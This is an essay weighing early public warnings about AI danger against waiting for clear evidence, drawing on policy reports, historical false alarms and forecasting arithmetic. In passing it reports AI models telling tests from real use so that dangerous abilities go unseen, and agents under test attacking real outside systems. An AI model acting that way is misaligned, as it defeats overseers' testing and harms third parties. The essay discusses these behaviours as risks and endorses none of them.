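# Whether to warn early about AI danger or wait for stronger evidence

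## The choice between warning early and waiting

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes suspect that it may become dangerous but cannot yet show that it will. They must decide when to say so, whom to tell and how forcefully. An early warning gives governments time to prepare, but if the danger does not appear when expected, fewer people may listen to the next warning. Experts on leaded petrol, acid rain and mobile phones faced versions of the same choice.

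Suppose that in December 2026 a researcher at an AI company estimates a one in ten chance of a loss of control within three years, meaning that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The researcher has suggestive test results but no actual case. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time could not pose this risk but were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision.

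The researcher could publish now, or start with a private warning to officials or legislators. The researcher could also wait for a demonstration, meaning a test or incident that shows a dangerous ability or behaviour in a way non-specialists can recognise.

Outsiders will struggle to check what the researcher tells them. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies keep private much of what they know about safety problems during development and their models' results on internal tests. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. So outsiders have to judge the warning largely by judging the researcher.

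### Two ways of being wrong

To warn about a danger is to tell people who could act that it is likely enough to justify preparing for it now. A researcher who puts the chance of a danger at one in ten expects that it won't happen, but may still be right to warn about it. If ten researchers each gave a well-judged warning about a separate one-in-ten danger, on average nine of the dangers would never happen.

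One possible mistake is to warn too soon. A warning is premature if the danger has not appeared by the time the audience expected it, even if it appears later. The warner may then lose credibility, which is the audience's readiness to believe the warner and act on what they say. The audience's expectation matters as much as the warner's words. If someone warns of "one chance in ten within three years", listeners may remember the three years and forget the odds.

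The opposite mistake is to leave too little lead time, the time institutions have to prepare between a warning and the arrival of the danger. If the researcher's danger arrived in December 2029, a warning now would give them three years. A warning in June 2029, after some convincing test, would give them six months. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so six months might allow little more than emergency measures.

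No one can choose when or how AI danger will be demonstrated. The demonstration may come from a laboratory test, while there is still time to act, or from an accident that itself causes the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability altogether. A researcher who waits for a demonstration is therefore relying partly on the quality of the tests.

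The choice is hard because an audience cannot at first tell a premature warning from a false alarm, meaning a warning of a danger that never appears even though no one prevented it. In both cases, the expected date passes and nothing happens. Leaded petrol shows how long this confusion can last. In 1925 many experts in the United States warned that adding lead to petrol would probably harm health, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Almost nobody outside the industry researched the matter for several decades afterwards. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the industrial revolution. Someone looking back from 1945 would have seen a twenty-year-old warning and very little evidence to support it, because hardly anyone was measuring the harm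 already under way.

It can take decades to learn whether a warning was right. Allan Mazur (2004), looking for signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones at the outset, studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s so that he would have 30 to 50 years of later evidence on each. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They found that the risk was real in about a third of them. In one of these, acid rain, critics had written that it posed little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged high-elevation spruce and fir. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, scientists had still not settled the question. Only four cases counted as regulatory false positives, meaning that a regulator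 had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no such risk: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize.

Specialists dispute even this sorting. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized an earlier publication of the same study for using criteria that label highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating an ambiguous statistical association as a known cause. Cox argued that researchers using such criteria would find few false positives even if there were many. If specialists cannot agree decades later on how many false positives there were, a legislator has little hope of classifying a warning about AI when first hearing it.

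Even a warning that works may be discredited, because if institutions prepare and the harm doesn't occur, sceptics can cite its absence as proof that there was never any danger.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of the researcher's problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. The abilities of AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm.

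The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures might turn out ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared or, after a sudden leap in abilities, make mitigation impossible. The 2026 edition words this dilemma slightly differently. The new wording gives more weight to the danger of acting early, adding that policymakers may entrench a measure that does not work, and no longer mentions that mitigation could become impossible. Neither version quantifies the two dangers or settles which one a government should prefer to risk.

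*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the 2025 passage in full as a frame for thinking about regulation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work), takes a firmer position. It accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but still rules out waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It recommends assessing each risk separately. Developers would prepare now for risks that foreseeable improvements could bring, and put off those that depend on abilities not yet foreseeable. This is sensible, but the researcher's one-in-ten danger is hard to place in either group.

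The choice is hardest where scientific evidence is most limited. There is already solid evidence of harms from AI-generated media, but for risks that may come with future abilities, Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Even summarising the evidence in time has proved difficult. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were issuing an update to the 2025 edition of their annual report ahead of schedule because a yearly report could not keep pace with the field.

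### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described much the same bind for technology in general. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can steer a technology easily but do not know enough about its consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

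*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today anyone can see those effects, but change is difficult because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many.

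Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless and instead recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers have neglected his advice to keep several technical options open so that society never relies on just one.

Croy objects to this because being able to correct mistakes costs money, and someone who cannot predict the harm at all cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy answers that total ignorance is rare. People can make somewhat reliable predictions about most technologies, and the useful work is finding out how reliable those predictions are. That seems right, and it describes the researcher's position well. A one-in-ten estimate is still knowledge, though weak, and the question is what it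 justifies.

The record since 1980 is also better than Collingridge's argument would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension is real but that industrial democracies have often coped with it. For example, they cleaned up cars after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The article makes two qualifications that are important for AI. Late control counts as success only if the damage builds without sudden collapse and people can still reverse it. Control has also worked best when people were already familiar with how a technology does harm, and worse when, among other things, its capabilities were diffuse, expansive and hard to define. General-purpose AI, which can take on a wide variety of tasks, looks much more like the technologies that were harder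 to control.

At the end of 2026, AI has some features of both of Collingridge's stages. Changing course is already hard, as in the later stage, because more than a billion people use AI and a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education. Yet its capabilities are still changing, as in the earlier stage. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that act with limited human oversight, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The strongest public models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and during the year agents under test attacked real computer systems outside the test. People who want to warn about the danger may therefore have little time to do so.

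### Warning the public, warning officials and regulating

Both dilemmas are about when a government should act on a technology, while the researcher is deciding when to warn people about its dangers. People who argue over early warnings tend to treat when to warn the public, when to warn officials and when to regulate as one question, but a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

Legislatures and agencies that regulate AI have to specify who must do what, and their rules bind even people who never believed the warning. A public warning needs no such detail and binds nobody, but the person who gives it cannot control who hears it or how newspapers shorten it. Officials who receive a private warning can ask to see the tests behind it and keep them confidential. They can also ignore the warning, since voters do not know they received it.

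The decision to warn about AI danger can be made separately from the decision to regulate it. Bengio and colleagues describe severe risks in public but make no specific policy recommendations. A government that doubts the warnings can still pass a modest rule that produces evidence whether or not the danger is real. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents.

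The two camps in this debate disagree mainly about warning the public. Most people who favor waiting mean that experts should not alarm the public yet. They object much less to briefing officials, and opinions on regulation vary within both camps. Yet both camps regularly use arguments about regulation to settle whether to warn the public, where those arguments do not always apply. One fair objection to early rules is that they may entrench bad measures, but a public warning does not entrench any measure. Similarly, the risk that waiting may make mitigation impossible is a reason for somebody to start preparing soon, but it does not settle whether the public must be warned first.

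Four false positives out of 88 cases is weaker encouragement to speak up than it sounds, because Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation and did not count alarms on which no regulator had acted. They therefore left out the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The vaccine scare followed a 1998 study of 12 children and caused great public concern, but it was not a regulatory false positive because no regulator acted on it. It is still exactly the kind of case that should worry a researcher deciding whether to go to the newspapers.

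## The case for waiting until the evidence is clear

Several well-known advocates of restraint in public warnings expect AI to do serious harm. They object to early alarm on four grounds: forecasters misjudge when a danger will come, officials have little attention to spare, alarming proposals can leave behind lasting powers and opponents, and the claims in most warnings have no sound basis. Most of them oppose confident dates or drastic demands, and would not ask the researcher to keep quiet.

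### Right about the danger, wrong about the date

In 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research company, had a language model called GPT-2 that wrote unusually coherent text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and it beat the previous best results on seven of the eight tasks OpenAI tried. OpenAI's researchers had seen performance jump as they made the model bigger, so they expected much stronger successors. They wrote a blog post about what such models might do, some of it alarming, and released the technology in stages during the year, instead of publishing a paper and releasing the full model with it as they normally would have.

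The post warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded its rival Anthropic. Five years later, in issue 375 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) recalled that people had reacted badly. Some thought the staged release was odd marketing, some found it an affront to academic norms, and others saw young people making claims about a world they did not understand.

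Clark found that everything on the list had come true, but mostly much later, through far better systems, and so far with milder effects than he and his colleagues had expected. They had missed what was probably the most disruptive use of language models by 2024, mass-producing low-grade text to make money online.

He thinks the timing was wrong because OpenAI's researchers had asked what a malicious OpenAI would do with the model, when few groups in the world had comparable skill and money. Large-scale misuse was not possible until there were products as simple to use as ChatGPT. The researchers had also tested too little. Their study comparing synthetic news articles with real ones helped to ground the discussion, but they had no experiment to support the claim about impersonation.

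Clark compares the forecaster to an investor who is right about a share but runs out of money before its price moves. He writes that people who understand a technology can often foresee what it will do, but have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He argues that policy should therefore rest on a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" instead of a confident bet on one future. His main example is for governments to measure what AI systems can do and monitor their effects on society. OpenAI had recommended this in the GPT-2 post, and it is the only part of the post that Clark says he is still confident about.

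This is a single case judged by one of its participants, but his judgment is more persuasive because it goes against himself. The best reply is that errors of timing can go either way. OpenAI's researchers expected misuse too soon, but Clark's explanation doesn't imply that forecasters will always err in that direction. If the researcher with the one-in-ten estimate cannot date the danger, it may come in 2027 as easily as in 2035, and a government that needs years to prepare cannot count on having them. An unreliable date is a better reason to give a wide range, or no date at all, than to delay the warning.

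Clark has continued to speak out, even after drawing his own lesson. In March 2025, the AI blogger Willison (2025) quoted Clark's promise that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about the speed of AI progress, and his separate remark to *Politico* that they expected powerful systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In a 2026 lecture at Oxford (*Import AI 458*), Clark gave more specific forecasts, by month, including a Nobel-winning discovery by a team of humans and AI in April 2027 and systems that design their own successors by December 2028. He also said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be coordinated. Two years earlier, he had listed a temporary worldwide shutdown among the proposals that troubled him.

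### What a warning asks of an official

In the April 2025 essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult" (*Import AI 410*; "eschatological" means concerned with the end of the world), Clark imagines a senior policymaker receiving one of these warnings. The policymaker thinks about a land war in Europe while making coffee and about rising prices over breakfast. On the way to work, the policymaker notes that the United States and China seem to be heading for a collision, then reads a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then a worried young person with a PhD arrives to announce that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everyone will die unless the government deals with it now.

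Policymakers first have to learn about AI. Their overworked staff must either take on another subject or drop one that matters to voters, such as medical problems or jobs. Some of the experts they consult call the technology hype, some call it hugely important but want no regulation, and others think it will probably kill everyone.

Every response then has drawbacks. Export controls on computer chips hurt a large industry and add to international tension. A new government institute takes scarce people or money from other work. To get voluntary commitments, the policymaker must negotiate with companies that have more staff and better information, and critics will say afterwards that the companies captured the government. Legislation uses up political favours, draws attacks from people who think it too weak or too strong, and makes its sponsors answer for the consequences for years. A policymaker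 who succeeded at all of this would have averted or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of. The young expert would probably call these measures the bare minimum and ask for more.

Clark's sketch helps to explain why officials find a request harder to grant when it comes too soon. Without clear evidence, they cannot point to public demand or expert consensus. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the early years similarly in June 2026. He wrote that AI seemed "a much more mundane technology" to people who looked only at what it could do at the time, and that it was hard to convince most policymakers to do anything but leave it alone. He added that even if policymakers had been willing to act, the right policies would have been difficult to design, since nobody knew exactly what form the effects would take.

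Waiting doesn't reduce all of these difficulties, however. An official who will one day have to deal with AI must learn about it eventually, and after a disaster would have to learn in a hurry from the same experts, with the same disagreements. Waiting mainly makes it politically easier to pass a law. Clark's argument is therefore a good one against demanding legislation too soon, but much weaker against briefing an official early.

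A resignation in September 2026 is also evidence against the idea that early warnings use up the public's attention. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that month with a public warning that AI could end humanity. It was at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, according to an article in Fortune (2026), yet it made a bigger impression than the earlier ones. One episode can't show that the earlier warnings used up no attention, especially since senior colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Officials also have limited time, however interested the public is. Experiments on false alarms are a better guide to how repeated warnings affect an audience.

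Coxon's warning had the fault that Clark's essay would lead us to expect. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had not answered "the most essential question", which was what people were supposed to do about it. A warner who leaves that question open leaves officials to do all the difficult work. But modest requests attract criticism too. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim objected that Amodei warns of civilizational catastrophe while his policy proposals seem to have been "written for a different world". A warner can answer both critics by making a small request and saying how much of the danger it would not address.

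Clark wrote that he did not mean to excuse policymakers or criticise the people who warn them, and he has continued to warn in public. Six months later, he wrote in a note to a speech on "appropriate fear" that something is happening inside AI systems that nobody can fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary" (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 431*).

### Powers that stay and opponents who organise

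In his 2024 retrospective, Clark also argued that the more a proposal dwells on risk, the more power it tends to give to some regulator, and that governments are reluctant to give power back. Policy, in his words, "is a ratchet", so whatever power a government receives today is the least it will have in future. He pointed to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its apparent discouraging effect on reactor construction. He therefore increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development, make large open-source models harder to release, or set up new bureaucracies.

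A restriction can quickly lose its benefit while the agency enforcing it keeps all its powers. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at no more than about $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of a model of the same class at around $20. By then, a law licensing such models would have had to cover hobbyists training them at home.

Early warnings can also provoke opposition. After OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, other groups built and released comparable models, including Salesforce's CTRL. Clark suspects that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had simply released the model, because some of them wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

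Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe something similar in politics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that sceptics of catastrophic risk formed a camp in 2024, especially during the debate over California's AI safety bill. The bill's opponents included companies protecting their interests, as well as scholars and advocates for progress, many of whom thought the government was exceeding its authority because of unconvincing arguments.

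In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He argues that this made a backlash inevitable, that the subject became polarised, and that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities, more than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

The evidence that such harm lasts is mixed. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions. The essay also gives a better example of the ratchet: after terrorists began using dynamite, the federal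 government expanded its surveillance of the public, though it was responding to attacks rather than to an early warning. Anyone who fears government overreach also has a reason to dislike waiting, because legislators who act just after a disaster may hand over more power with less thought.

Opposition may also be temporary. California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, but the state enacted the narrower SB 53 a year later. It is also hard to tell how much of the backlash the warnings caused, because investment in AI was soaring in the same years and politicians might have turned towards its opportunities anyway.

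In most of these cases, people organised against a demand, such as withholding a model or restricting companies. A warning without either demand gives them less to oppose. Clark and Amodei also lead a company that strict rules would bind, which is a reason to give the cases from outside AI more weight than their impressions of the AI debate.

### Probabilities without grounds

Fortune (2026) reported that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called a 10% estimate not unreasonable, while Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, rejected the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. An official hearing these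 views would want to know how the 10% estimate was reached.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster can satisfactorily defend a probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the past crashes of similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by using a physical model to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a reliable model of the technical progress and government behaviour that the risk from AI depends on.

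That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and proven skill in forecasting. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' graph.

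A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust them about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes one in a hundred. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only about 1% of events, and their scores on each of those events differ only slightly.

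If the floor is ε (here 0.01), the average gap on the affected events is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. Those events make up a fraction ε of the total, so the average gap over all events is roughly ε². Chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting a gap of ε² takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts. For a floor of 1%, that is a hundred million. Detecting a floor of 10% would take about ten thousand, but few people will ever make that many.

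Their deeper objection is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and in a liberal democracy it should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Expressing a guess as a percentage does not make it a justification. Listeners also interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Axios pointed out in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as it would hear the same odds from Boeing's head of safety.

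One of the essay's readers commented that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they have no past cases from which to calculate that either. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, answers that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful for policy, partly because they show who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true of nearer milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor are happy to see people forecast, but the arithmetic above suggests that it helps much less with extinction.

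An example from *AI as Normal Technology* suggests a better reply. In early 2025 astronomers estimated a chance of about 2% that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a risk speculative, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that more research could settle the matter. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own, in the same category. Yet the astronomers published their estimate before they had the further measurements. They could do so because other astronomers could check the method and everyone knew that more observations were coming. A researcher who warns about AI has no method that others can check in this way, but can still say in advance which observations would raise or lower the estimate.

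Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against restrictions. They ask forecasters to explain their reasoning, not to stop publishing, and say governments should adopt policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Their 2025 list of such policies includes early warning systems, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. They also expected that a badly behaved AI system would fail in less critical settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 are a problem for that view, because the damage came from the tests themselves.

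In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. More extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. Voluntary testing before release is near the mild end of their scale and could give defenders time to prepare, while licensing AI models is a much more serious step.

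They would rather improve resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully and help hospitals and power grids find their security flaws. This argument is also an early warning, though it calls for moderate measures. They write that many of these institutions will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and that governments that neglect the work may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

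### A century of failed prophecies

The political scientist John Mueller comes closest to opposing early warning as such. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), published nine days after news of Coxon's resignation, compares the 10% figure with a century of similar talk. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells thought the end of everything we call life was close at hand, and the ambassador Joseph Grew was certain of war with the Soviet Union. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it.

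The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting. According to Mueller, alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI. The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, an opinion piece by Marc Hyden from the same month, compares fears of an AI doomsday to the claim that the Mayan calendar predicted the end of the world in 2012.

Mueller's list of failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out the warnings that came true. When Hansen and Tickner checked a similar list case by case, about a third of the risks proved real. For predictions of extinction, the record can contain only failures, since nobody would be left to record a correct one. Even Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which looks for a common pattern behind predictions of technological doom, accepts that each has its own reasoning and needs evaluating separately from the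 trend. One of Mueller's examples was also half right, since the next war came and killed tens of millions of people, although the armies hardly used the gas that people had feared.

Most of the people Mueller quotes were also certain of disaster. Wells said the end could not be evaded, and Morgenthau that nothing could be done. Their record is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that disaster is coming, but a much weaker reason to distrust a researcher who puts the chance at one in ten. Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". But society is unlikely to decide to do so unless somebody has pointed out the danger. Mueller does not consider whether decades of alarm about nuclear war helped to prevent one.

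He does notice that today's alarmists are more careful than Morgenthau was. He jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, they will be free to proclaim that they were "90 percent right". This is a real fault, because someone who gives a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade has made a forecast that humanity's survival can't refute. The remedy is to add predictions that could fail sooner, such as what AI systems will be able to do in next year's tests. OpenAI's researchers did part of this in 2019 by naming particular misuses, which Clark could check one by one five years later.

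## The case for warning before the evidence is clear

Waiting for clear evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive in time to act on it. Supporters of early public warnings doubt that it will. They also think that people worry too much about false alarms, that timid wording is itself harmful, and that the public has a right to know what experts believe.

### Smoke without an alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an essay arguing that no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence would ever sound. He wrote that smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since alarms usually ring when nothing is burning, yet people who hesitate when they see smoke will leave a building when the alarm goes off. He explained that everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard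 it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He took his evidence from an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which smoke came through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Among students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real participants sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), rather than in three of the eight.

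Yudkowsky thought that people in AI were behaving like those groups, each staying calm because the others looked calm. He expected no later event to end this calm, because people can always dispute what a sign means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned partly that computers had improved and partly that chess was easier than it had seemed. Insiders also misjudge how soon a technology will arrive. By Yudkowsky's account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

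At one conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively.

He also suggests a test for anyone who feels too uncertain to act. They can ask whether they would be comfortable acting if everyone on Earth put the chance of artificial general intelligence within some number of years at 50% and agreed on the right response. If so, their hesitation comes from a fear of standing alone and has little to do with when the technology will arrive.

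The smoke experiment supports Yudkowsky less than he thought. Latané and Darley leaned towards a different explanation, that people who see others relaxed fail to recognise the danger at all. Participants who had stayed put said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas". For someone deciding whether to warn, the two explanations have much the same implication, because one visibly worried person both gives others information and makes it more acceptable to worry. But the smoke was harmless, so the groups that sat still were right that there was no danger.

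The bystander effect seems to fade when the danger is obvious. The Psychologist reported an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman and could go to help her. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had someone sitting with them. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies best while a danger is still ambiguous, and a sufficiently obvious incident might still work as an alarm.

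Daniel Stalder of the University of Wisconsin-Whitewater re-examined earlier studies and found that when bystanders could communicate only in limited ways, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person. Each bystander in a group may be less likely to help, but a group has more people who might. This finding is more encouraging if society needs only one person to speak up about AI danger than if it needs many institutions to prepare.

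Katja Grace (2021), who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that people usually wait for an alarm, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rang and the participants sitting with actors stayed in the room. She names the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, climate change and Covid as dangers that people acted on without a single event making it respectable to worry. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few people who disliked certain experiments and grew until biologists met at Asilomar in 1975, though other scientists opposed them to the end. In her account, evidence accumulates, people talk, and a few brave people warn early despite the embarrassment.

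These examples weaken Yudkowsky's premise but help his conclusion, since early warners start the process that Grace describes. They are less encouraging for anyone who wants quick action. Several countries banned CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, without an alarm, but they did so after the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence for the danger was strong. Grace says the process is not obviously adequate for the challenge of AI.

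Yudkowsky also expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep dismissing the danger almost until the end. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So attitudes can change considerably without an alarm, much as Grace's account suggests.

The lack of an alarm is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Dangers that never arrive will have no agreed signal either, so Yudkowsky's argument applies equally well to any fear. Grace similarly argues that someone who saw no reason to act on AI should not start acting merely because no alarm is coming.

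Yudkowsky was also arguing with researchers who wanted to put off technical work on AI safety, which they could have begun without telling the public anything. His essay is most persuasive against people who plan to wait until everyone agrees. Anyone who plans to wait should be able to name the evidence they are waiting for and say how much time would be left when it came.

### Ninety-nine false alarms

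Even if no clear signal will come, early warnings could do more harm than good if false alarms do enough damage. Grace considered this possibility in 2026 on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, starting from the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The boy was lying, but people are now accused of "crying wolf" when they openly raise an alarm about something that turns out fine. Grace thinks many have come to dread doing this even once.

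Grace reasons that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as turning out for nothing, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. A warning is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a wolf is above one in a hundred. This break-even probability is the warning threshold, and it equals 1/k when the harm is k times as great as the burden of a warning. The researcher's one-in-ten danger is ten times the threshold on Grace's figures, so the researcher should speak up.

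Several people have asked Grace whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She used to assure them that she knew of nobody who had. She now thinks she conceded too much by accepting that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful. OpenAI's 2019 post about GPT-2 comes close to an example, though its warning was mostly premature rather than false.

The arithmetic leaves out the main point of the fable, that villagers stop responding after false alarms. Suppose each false alarm leads 1% of the villagers who still respond to stop. About 37% would turn out for the hundredth alarm. If each false alarm leads 5% to stop, fewer than 1% would turn out, and the wolf would eat the flock even though the 99 earlier warnings were well judged. The warning threshold therefore depends on both the size of the harm and the heeding rate, the probability that a given warning leads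 its audience to act.

One of Grace's readers suggested that people hate false alarms because alarms are going off all the time. An official who could tolerate ninety-nine false alarms from a single researcher could not tolerate as many from each person worried about pandemics, wars and banks. The cost of acting on a warning also varies. Fixing hospitals' security flaws is cheap even if no attack comes, while stopping companies from training models is expensive. Grace's hundredfold ratio is an illustration, not an estimate for either case.

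Her argument also needs an audience that can tell a stated 5% chance of an event from a prediction that it will happen. Scott Alexander shows why this matters in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, using two theories about the war in Ukraine. In one, each new type of weapon the United States sends has a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a tactical nuclear weapon; in the other, the chance is zero. Someone who considers the theories equally likely should, after three such deliveries without a nuclear strike, lower the probability of the first only from 50% to 48.5%.

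In general, a listener who starts with even odds between a warner's stated probability p and no risk at all should, after n uneventful warnings, put this much confidence in the warner's view:

(1 − p)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − p)ⁿ)

If someone warns three times of a 5% chance of danger and nothing happens, that confidence falls only to 46%. But if the listener remembers the 5% as something like 90%, it falls to about 0.1%. Someone who gave sound odds each time could lose almost all credibility because people misremembered them. The researcher can reduce this risk a little by saying outright that the danger probably won't arrive.

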